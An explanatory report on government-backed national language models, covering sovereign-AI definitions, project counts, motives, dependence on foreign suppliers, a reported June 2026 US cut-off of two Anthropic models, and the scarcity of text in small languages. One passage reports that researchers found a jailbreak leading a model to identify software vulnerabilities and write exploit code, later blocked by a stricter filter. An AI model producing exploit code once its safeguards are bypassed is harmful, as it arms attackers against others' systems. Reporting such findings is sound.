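# National language models, and how governments and civil society can shape AI development

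## What a national language model is and who is building one

A national language model is a large language model that a country builds or adapts at home, with government backing, for its own languages and needs. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and this lets them answer questions, write and translate. Companies in the United States and China make almost all of the most capable models, known as frontier models. Since the end of 2022, dozens of other governments have begun paying for models of their own, usually as part of a wider policy called sovereign AI, a government-backed effort to gain control over the computing, models or data that a country's AI relies on.

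The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a running count of these efforts. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, and concern about that concentration prompted other governments to act.

### How a language model works

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Given the Swedish words "Stockholm är Sveriges", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a model with decent Swedish gives most of the probability to "huvudstad" (capital). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (usually billions of them) that determine the result of the calculation.

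Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, sets those numbers. When a team trains a model from scratch, the parameters start at random values. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The program is reducing the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This value is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of style. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says pretraining takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions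 of dollars.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on data such as requests paired with good answers. Teams that cannot afford to pretrain a model can use continued pretraining, in which they train someone else's base model further on new text, such as a large collection of Thai web pages, before fine-tuning it.

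Singapore's SEA-LION, a state-funded family of models for 11 Southeast Asian languages with a budget of roughly $52 million, includes models trained from scratch and models built on existing ones. Pablo Chavez describes the first three versions in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024). The team trained the first version from scratch on 980 billion tokens, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For the second, it took Llama 3, from the American company Meta, continued the pretraining on regional text, and then fine-tuned the result to follow instructions in regional languages. The third version started from Google's Gemma 2.

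Meta and Google made this possible by releasing the parameters of those models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, within the terms of its licence. When a model is available only through an API (application programming interface), users send text over the internet to the owner's computers, and the owner can change the terms or withdraw the service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall open weights after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. But a ministry afraid of losing access wants a model that cannot be recalled, and most national projects favour openness themselves. Of 50 government-backed language model projects that Chavez (2026) examined in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 43 had released their weights in some form or promised to. Only three were clearly closed, including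 a model for internal use by the government of Oman.

### What counts as sovereign

"Sovereign AI" has no agreed definition. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares the definitions in use. The World Economic Forum's is about reducing a nation's reliance on foreign technology, while IBM's covers an "organization's or nation's capacity" to control its AI, so it could also apply to a bank. CSET prefers to speak of partial sovereignty, because countries control some layers of the AI stack (the chips, data centres, data, models and applications behind an AI service) and rent or import the others.

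Two definitions are precise enough to apply to a particular case. The first, from CNAS, defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. To qualify for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project needs a documented government instrument, such as a law, contract or grant, and a real contribution of money, land, computing time or similar resources. Its stated aim must be to serve national security, the economy, or culture and language. It must also meet a minimum size. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $250,000 for a model or dataset and $2 million for infrastructure. CNAS excludes partnerships that exist only in press releases and contracts that merely buy access to a commercial model. It has no test for a model's language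 or the source of its training text.

That is the main difference from the definition in a study at Seoul National University. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, found no accepted meaning in the academic literature, so they went through policy reports, industry memos and interviews to see how people used the term. They settled on three criteria for a sovereign large language model (LLM):

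1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in close alignment with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
2. The training data is local, or the developers have selected it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. Its backers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones.

K2-Think, which a state university in Abu Dhabi released in September 2025, meets the first definition but appears not to meet the second. It is in the CNAS index, and Chavez calls it a flagship sovereign model. The paper *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for mathematical reasoning built on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on a public collection of worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards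 correct answers, on nearly 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and similar fields. All the datasets were publicly available, and no part of the training was meant to capture the language or culture of the Emirates. Chae and colleagues did not assess K2-Think, but it seems unlikely to meet their second criterion.

Conversely, Chae and colleagues count Alibaba's Qwen2 as a sovereign model, while CNAS excludes all Chinese and American projects because its index is meant to track other countries. Whether sovereign models seem to succeed or fail therefore depends a good deal on which list is used. K2-Think's mathematics scores are impressive for a 32-billion-parameter model, but they are not evidence of how well national models serve Arabic speakers.

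### From GPT-SW3 to a worldwide policy

Sweden started earlier than most countries. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, and the research institute RISE built GPT-SW3, which followed a Swedish-only model from 2022. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023) describe it in *GPT-SW3* as the first native large generative model for the North Germanic languages. They trained a series of models, the largest with 40 billion parameters, on about 320 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and computer code. They say that finding enough good text was arguably the hardest part. They had to compile their own collection because none existed, and English still made up nearly a quarter of the training mix. They also gave the model a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice that of the first Llama, to improve its performance in smaller languages such as Icelandic.

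The project ran on 160 GPUs. According to Chavez, the Swedish government's disclosed contribution was about $560,000. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of national efforts for Ukrainian policymakers, traces the project partly to Sweden's ageing population, which will leave public bodies with fewer people to process texts and write reports.

GPT-SW3 has become dated quickly. *Reading the News* (2026), a study of models for Swedish journalism, compares its 6.7-billion-parameter version with a Swedish adaptation of Llama of similar size. GPT-SW3 scores about 10 points on judging the sentiment of reviews, against about 80 for the Llama adaptation, though the two score about the same on judging whether sentences are grammatical. AI Sweden itself has since released models that start from Llama 3. Newer projects that train models from scratch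 use far more data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which presents its models as an open foundation for sovereign AI in Japan, says each was trained on approximately 12 trillion tokens, nearly forty times as many as GPT-SW3.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made language models, previously a specialist interest, a concern for national governments. OpenAI kept the model private. Bondarenko and colleagues recount that teams around the world tried to reproduce it but ran short of computing power and data, which governments then began to fund. Taiwan responded in 2023 by putting $7.4 million into TAIDE, a version of Llama adapted with Taiwanese government and media text, partly to give its citizens an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which by law must adhere to "core socialist" values.

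The slogan "sovereign AI" owes much to Nvidia, a chip company. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog, quotes him as saying that national AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Zawya noted that Huang had already been pressing the idea on governments. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the advice, because countries need high-end AI chips to follow it. BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024) put the company's market value at $1.73 trillion and attributed it to dominance in those chips. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and governments had reasons of their own. By August 2026 Nvidia had removed the word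 "sovereign" from its blog post, which now carries the headline "Every Country Needs AI".

### How many projects there are, and who pays

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports one project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by the middle of 2026. An earlier version of the index page had 185, but the current CNAS page and the August analysis both give 184, so that is the safer number. The starting count of one slightly exaggerates the growth. CNAS counts only projects that governments announced or activated from December 2022 onwards, so the count was bound to begin near zero, and it leaves out Sweden's earlier work. The later growth does not depend on that cutoff. Governments launched 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, which is more than in all of 2024.

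In 2023, most of the governments backing national language models were in rich countries in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. The ten countries that joined in 2026 are all lower- and middle-income economies, including Ghana, Nepal, Paraguay and Papua New Guinea. India has the most projects, with 11. Many countries have made only a limited commitment, with 40 percent backing a single project.

Most of these projects are for infrastructure, not language models. Data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers computing time make up 59 percent of the total. Models make up 32 percent, and data, which the Swedish team found hardest to get, makes up 9 percent. These shares are approximate. CNAS says it counts a project with several parts under each heading, so the shares should add up to more than 100 percent, and a note on the same page puts models at about 63 projects, or 34 percent.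 The trend towards infrastructure is still fairly clear, since it accounted for 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026.

Investment is far more concentrated than activity. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the investment that governments and their partners have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. The index includes both Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion, and the University of Cape Town's shared computing centre for African researchers, which has a grant of about $4.2 million. CNAS cautions that its totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. The totals are therefore a better guide to what countries hope to build than to what is already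 operating.

### Why governments do it

CNAS identifies four motives: security, economic growth, culture and autonomy. Security covers protecting sensitive data and having access to advanced AI for defence and intelligence. The economic motive is the hope of investment, jobs and productivity; Singapore, for example, wants to be the region's AI hub. The cultural motive is the wish for systems that reflect local languages and norms. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy tested a model (unrelated to TAIDE) that was supposed to handle traditional Chinese text better, but when asked for the date of National Day, it gave 1 October, which is China's. Autonomy is the wish not to depend on American or Chinese suppliers. Australia's science agency has argued that a national model might become necessary if foreign ones grew too expensive, became unavailable or changed abruptly.

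The motives overlap, and others divide them differently. CSET combines security and the economy into a single "national interest" and adds soft power, the pursuit of influence abroad. Spain is a good example of soft power. In 2022 its government allocated €1 billion over five years to a plan for Spanish and the country's other languages, and *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes the plan's explicit aim as dominating AI services in Latin America. Kayser-Bril sees such spending as a continuation of state-building, with governments commissioning models as they once commissioned dictionaries. The head of Serbia's e-government services has called a new national model an instrument of "state sovereignty". Official statements are an imperfect guide to motives because, as Chavez observes, very few governments mention defence or intelligence when they announce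 these projects, though both are probably background motives.

A government may also want to process a language for reasons its speakers don't share. No government has funded a model fluent in Romani, and Kayser-Bril reports fears that one could help the police eavesdrop on Roma people. Such objections usually reach developers and ministries through civil society, the organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions, campaign groups, language communities and professional bodies. AlgorithmWatch, which published Kayser-Bril's article, is one of these groups.

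The spending raises two questions. The first is whether national models achieve what governments want from them. This needs testing separately for each motive, because a model can bring in investment and still perform poorly in the national language. The second is whether public bodies and civil society can shape how AI develops when a few very large companies own the best models and most of the computing power.

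## Dependence on foreign models and what a national model removes

Governments that want a national model for security or autonomy are concerned about how they access foreign ones. A ministry that uses ChatGPT, or Claude from the American company Anthropic, has no copy of the model's parameters, so it cannot keep running the model if the company cuts off access.

A company may stop providing a service because its own government tells it to. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, gives two older examples. In October 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela, including the ability to open PDF documents, after an executive order from the Trump administration. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under American sanctions since 2025, can no longer use digital services from the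 United States.

The company can also raise its price. The French AI and Digital Council expects this once OpenAI and Anthropic go public, because both have heavily subsidised access to their best models. Recent prices only partly support this worry. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduces a mid-range model, Terra, that performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. The risk is therefore greater for customers who always need the newest model than for those who can accept the previous one's performance.

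The owner also controls how the model behaves, and can replace it or tighten its filters at any time. The owner decides how long to keep what customers type, and the courts and intelligence agencies of its country can obtain whatever it stores. A tax office or a police force may find that unacceptable even if nobody ever reads the text. Finally, defence and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive files on networks isolated from the internet, where a model can run only if someone installs a copy.

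A government that holds a model's parameters and runs them on its own machines avoids all of these problems. Until June 2026, officials worried that a leading model might be suddenly withdrawn, but they had never seen it happen.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for using the model to defend important software against attack. Fable 5 went on general release, with filters meant to block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the filters.

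Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, it had to end all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that American export controls on AI had until then mainly targeted chips and other hardware.

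Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone, including Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it gets past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic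 ran these tests itself and badly wanted the controls lifted, but if the results are right, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from foreign users.

Anthropic objected that the order followed no transparent process set out in law, and that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models.

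The company's earlier disputes with the administration make the motive for the June order hard to determine. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Officials may instead have wanted Fable 5 off the market altogether and used export controls because they were available. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Either way, foreign users lost the service because of a dispute that had little to do with them.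 This is worse for a dependent country than a deliberate sanction, because good relations with Washington do not protect against it.

The Trump administration next asked OpenAI to limit the release of its forthcoming model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a conversation about the model on 24 June between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Two days later OpenAI released the model only as a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners at launch and that the government had to approve each one. An AFP story in Dunya News, *OpenAI launches limited release of new model in US only* (2026), reported that all the partners were based in the United States, although their employees abroad could also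 use the model. OpenAI agreed to the request but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release after further testing.

In OpenAI's case, foreigners got the new model later than a few American companies did, but no customer lost a working service. That makes a delay easier for the US government to repeat than a recall, as does the smaller outcry it causes.

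On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Lutnick's letter ending the licence requirement, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), is dated 30 June, as is the revocation entry in Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, though press accounts variously put the length of the standoff at two or three weeks. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July.

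Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the Amazon technique. The filter does so in over 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic admitted that it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. After 7 July, subscribers on the main plans had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits. The company also promised the US government early access to future models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power. Bove reports that Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. A European ministry using Fable 5 in July was therefore using a product whose limits an American company had settled with American officials.

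### How Europe, Britain and Washington reacted

The European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, as reported in Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission had published a package of proposals to reduce this kind of dependence, so the episode strengthened an existing policy.

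National politicians were blunter. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects many of their statements. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Shamir notes in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) that the far-right politicians Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for sovereignty, which suggests the cause has support well beyond the political centre.

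In Britain, the MP Al Carns said, correctly, that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, though they had been able to use it for only three days. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British policy for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the most capable models now determine who wins in drone warfare and cyber security, and called AI capability the central question for national defence.

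Kahn reports that American critics disagreed about who was at fault. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while denying models to Britain. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, because a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

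The most developed criticism came from Cameron Kerry, who had handled a similar crisis as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls that the files revealed PRISM, a programme for gathering intelligence from international email traffic, and that a leaked slide carried the logos of several American internet companies. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them. Everyone else understood that it did apply to them, and foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. Washington later declassified much information and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States. Kerry argues that the Anthropic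 order again treated allies as adversaries and damaged the administration's own plan to get the world using American AI.

The comparison works well as a prediction about trust, but it is less helpful as a guide to what governments should do, because the threats differ. Snowden's files were about the reading of foreigners' data, and one response was to store data in Europe. The order of 12 June took away a service, which local storage would not prevent. The French AI and Digital Council similarly argues that hosting American services in data centres in France might help the country in negotiations but would not stop Washington from having them switched off.

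### What a national model would have replaced

Losing Fable 5 for those 18 days had little effect, because someone who lost it on a Friday night could open Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the next morning. Shamir, writing while the controls were still in force, judged GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5 and noted that open models were only months behind. Most work in the European economy did not need the best model anyway. Shamir expected the two sides to reach a deal, partly because the order also kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on the company's own models. The two sides reached one eleven days later.

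Users could not easily replace Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A government can use such a model to find and fix holes in its systems before an attacker finds them. Even before June, the EU had received an earlier version of Mythos about two months after a small group of American organisations. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla, though, argued that Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were too weak. No national model could have replaced Mythos 5. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told reporters that Europe will not be able to build models like Mythos in competition with the United States, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that even Mistral, the leading French developer, had "fallen far behind", according to The Decoder.

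Large AI companies spend far more than governments do on national models. Shamir puts Meta's capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion and notes that its models still do not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, Meta would spend Singapore's whole budget for SEA-LION, roughly $52 million, in about three and a half hours. A government that loses access to frontier models can therefore expect its national model to draft letters, summarise files and translate, which is what most officials want on most days, but not to match the frontier models it lost.

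Geiping warns that a broader cut-off, in which Washington barred foreigners from every American model during a trade war, could seriously damage the European economy if firms have processes that no longer function without strong AI. In that situation, a mediocre model that works would be very valuable. Shamir thinks Europe still has some time, since leading American models are not yet deeply embedded in its public administration or critical infrastructure. The security case for a fallback therefore rests on the risk of a cut-off more drastic than the events of June, and it gets stronger as governments use AI for more of their work.

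A foreign open-weight model can also serve as a fallback. A government that downloaded Llama or Qwen last year still has it, and no order to Meta or Alibaba can remove it. The copy does not change unless its users change it. It runs on an isolated network and sends nothing abroad, and it costs only the machines, electricity and staff. A foreign open-weight model on a government's own hardware therefore protects against each of the problems at the start of this section as well as a model trained at home from scratch. It may also be more capable. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable 5 on the tasks in the Amazon report, comes from Moonshot, which is known for releasing its models' weights.

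Training a model at home has a further benefit in the longer term. A downloaded model becomes outdated, and getting a newer one depends on the supplier's willingness to release it. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights. The US could also restrict their release, and the French AI and Digital Council mentions discussions in Congress that might lead to this. A country with people who have trained a model from scratch has some chance of building a replacement itself. Here the staff may matter more than the model, since an outdated national model is no more useful in an emergency than an outdated foreign one.

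Security alone is therefore mainly a reason to own hardware, keep tested copies of good open models and employ people who can run them. It supports training a national model only if the government also doubts that good open models will keep being released, or if foreign models handle its language badly.

### The foreign parts of a national model

A model that a government runs itself still depends on foreign suppliers for its other parts. More than three-fifths of the projects in CNAS's index disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a disclosed American partner. The proportion with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent in April 2026 to 37 percent in August, though some of these projects may have partners that they have not named.

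In such figures, a maker of network switches and the operator of a whole data centre each count as one partner, but how much harm a supplier could do, and how fast, depends on what it supplies.

Access through an API is the arrangement most exposed to a cutoff. Fable 5's service stopped within hours of the letter's arrival, and customers could only change supplier. A national model removes this dependence completely, provided it runs on machines under national control.

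That condition often fails. The Abu Dhabi government's AI cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips inside the emirate to keep sensitive government data there, but the American company Oracle operates it. If the US government sent Oracle an order like the one Anthropic received, the service could stop just as quickly, along with any Emirati model running on it. France's Adastra2, a €25 million addition to a national supercomputer, also contains American hardware, from AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. But an order to AMD would not turn it off, because a French public body owns the machine and another French institution runs it.

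Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. Even a model trained from scratch usually depends on that technology. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model that the South Korean government supports, on about 10 trillion tokens using up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Under a ban on chip exports, SK Telecom could keep using those chips, which it bought itself, but could not buy more. The country could run its current model for years, but its computing capacity would slowly shrink as parts broke, and it would lose the ability to train a competitive successor. The government would still have time to negotiate or look for other suppliers, which it would not have if a service disappeared overnight.

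European governments have already faced a limited form of such a ban. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Shamir recalls, sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips and put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe.

**Base models.** Many national models are built on other developers' models. The index has about 63 model projects, and 25 of them disclose which existing model they built on. Of those 25, 14 used Meta's Llama, which is a little over a fifth of all projects in the index. Models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba were considerably less common. The other 11 disclose only bases other than Llama, and the remaining projects either started from scratch or have not disclosed a base. The number trained from scratch reached 21 by June 2026, more than double the figure at the end of 2024.

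Llama's lead may also be fading. Chavez had already counted 14 Llama-based projects when he compiled the figures in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in January 2026, so Llama seems to have gained none in the following months. Mistral's last new project in those figures was Poland's PLLuM, announced in February 2025. Alibaba's Qwen had appeared in only one project before 2025, SEA-LION, but gained one in every quarter of that year: two in Thailand, one in Uganda, and K2-Think in the Emirates. Chavez estimates that at this pace Chinese weights could underlie about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027. Five projects are little evidence for that estimate, as he partly acknowledges, but three of the four new ones were in countries that the US government considers key partners.

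Meta and Alibaba cannot switch off a model that a country has already downloaded and adapted, but they can stop releasing new models openly, and both may do so. Meta's AI chief has said that its newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled that it too will become more closed. Such a decision would not immediately affect a government with a Llama-based model, but two years later the model would be dated. The government would then need a new base, perhaps from Google or Mistral, or the money to train a model from scratch.

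A country that moves from a rented American cloud service to its own machines still depends on American suppliers, but the threat it faces would take years to have an effect instead of hours. That is a real gain in security for a hospital or an army, so CNAS seems to go too far when it concludes that building national data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves the exposure to another layer.

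### Sovereignty as a product

The companies that supply these parts also market them as "sovereign". In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) describe a market in "sovereign" AI factories, clouds and language models, and warn that it lets private companies decide what sovereignty means. The group, made up of computer scientists and a historian, compares this market with the twentieth-century oil industry. Their paper opens with a 1942 map that Esso, now ExxonMobil, drew to show that oil was the key to victory, and a 2024 map that Nvidia drew to show investors its part in national AI projects around the world.

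The concession agreements of that period gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the oil-producing countries of the Middle East. The governments remained formally sovereign, but foreign companies controlled territory and the main source of national income. Yew and colleagues think AI contracts could leave governments similarly vulnerable, because a company promises modernity and growth but keeps control of the technology meant to deliver them.

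The paper explains why the sales pitch can be both accurate and misleading. Political scientists use "sovereignty" to mean control over what crosses a border, effective authority within the country, the exclusion of outside powers from that authority, or recognition by other states. A cloud that stores all its data inside the country provides control over what crosses the border, but if a foreign company runs it, outsiders still have some influence over how the country is governed. The vendor can correctly call the product sovereign in the first sense, while the minister who signs the contract believes it excludes outside powers.

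Yew and colleagues admit that the comparison with oil companies is imperfect, because AI companies come to sell something the host country lacks rather than to buy a resource it has. Oil is also found only in certain places, while vendors present AI as something every country can grow. They argue, however, that selling a product can hide what a company takes away, and they recommend that governments trace where their data goes and measure how much technical skill a project transfers to local people.

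Their comparison with oil concessions fits rented services much better than purchased machines. Oracle's position in Abu Dhabi somewhat resembles a concession, whereas AMD sold hardware to France, which now operates it. In one respect, AI buyers are worse off than the oil states were. Those states eventually nationalised their industries and kept the oil because it was in their ground. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would get chips that lose their value within a few years, and no one would sell it the next generation.

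Defenders of these projects answer that the critics have set an impossible standard, because no country controls everything AI needs. The United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas, as CNAS points out, and for most countries sovereignty means "managing rather than eliminating dependencies" by choosing the layers that matter most and accepting foreign suppliers for the rest. Kerry calls this managed interdependence and says not even the United States or China could develop AI entirely alone.

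American AI companies also depend on US allies, which gives those allies something to bargain with. Shamir points out that the semiconductor supply chain passes through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that much of the expertise in testing models is in Britain. The companies are also short of computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for capacity. Shamir argues that if Europe hosted more of these companies' data centres, the US government would be more hesitant to cut Europe off from their models. Röttger wants Europe to secure access through contracts tied to such investments, and to back those contracts with credible threats of trade retaliation.

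The events of June give little reason to rely on contracts. Anthropic had customers worldwide and strong commercial reasons to keep serving them, but it complied the same evening because an export order overrides a company's promises. This is why Röttger adds the trade threats, but there is no sign that foreign pressure shortened the episode. In Anthropic's account, the company worked out the settlement with US agencies and partners such as Amazon, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Shamir's kind of leverage works too slowly to keep a service running over a weekend, though it could matter in a longer dispute, when a shortage of Dutch or Taiwanese equipment would begin to do damage.

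"Managing dependence" can also become an excuse for doing nothing, since any contract with a foreign supplier could count as managing it. A government can set a stricter standard by asking how long each important system would keep working if the supplier suddenly stopped service, and what would replace it. An office that relies on one American API might lose its system the same day, while one with a tested open-weight model on its own servers could carry on for years, with somewhat worse answers.

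## How well language models serve small languages and countries

A foreign open-weight model is a good fallback only if it handles the country's language well. Many governments that fund national models believe foreign models do not. Thailand's national science agency, NSTDA, credits the country's own base model, ThaiLLM, with "understanding formal Thai and everyday slang better than foreign models".

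Claims like this treat fluency, local knowledge and values as one thing. Fluency means reading and writing the language as its speakers do. Local knowledge means knowing facts about the country, such as its laws, history and food. Values shape what the model recommends, what it treats as rude and whose account of a disputed event it gives. A model can have one of these and lack the others. It can explain Thai inheritance law incorrectly in faultless Thai, or describe a funeral rite correctly and then suggest something that would offend the mourners.

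### Too little text, and much of it translated

Language models learn from text, and most languages have little of it online. Chae and colleagues put the English share of the training text for GPT-3 and Llama 3 at 92 to 95 percent, which left 5 to 8 percent for all other languages combined.

Thai has tens of millions of speakers, but developers of Thai language models are still short of text. *JAI-1* (2025) describes a Thai-centred model whose developers gathered the publicly available, ready-made Thai text and got 61 billion tokens, only 0.13 billion of them from Thai Wikipedia. Each of Japan's LLM-jp-4 models was trained on roughly 200 times as much text as that whole collection.

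Most raw web pages are no use for training language models. *Mangosteen* (2025), an open collection of Thai text, began with 202 million web documents, which filtering cut to 25 million. The filtering raised scores on a test of Thai text generation from about 3 points to 11. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the finished collection of 47 billion tokens beat Llama 3.1 and the third version of Singapore's SEA-LION on Thai tests, though only by about two points.

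Governments can add text that is not on the web. The Phuket News reports that ThaiLLM's National Data Bank received donations from the National Library, the Office of the Council of State and others. Elsewhere, language communities collect text themselves.

Developers can also fill the gap by translating text from other languages. The JAI-1 team reached more than 300 billion Thai tokens partly by translating a corpus from the Korean company Upstage. Translated text teaches a model Thai grammar and vocabulary, but its subject matter is still foreign. For example, an American guide to renting a flat doesn't explain Thai tenancy law, even when it is translated into Thai.

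Translation also distorts testing. Developers often test a model's Thai or Korean with a translated American exam. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an exam shows only whether the model can answer Western-centred questions in another language.

### Why the same text costs more in some languages

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. English dominates the sample, so common English words end up as single tokens. A Thai or Amharic word that is rare in the sample stays in short pieces, sometimes single bytes. One Thai letter takes up three bytes in the standard encoding.

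The usual measure of this is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. AI companies charge by the token, which gives a simple formula:

cost per 1,000 words = 1,000 × fertility × price per token

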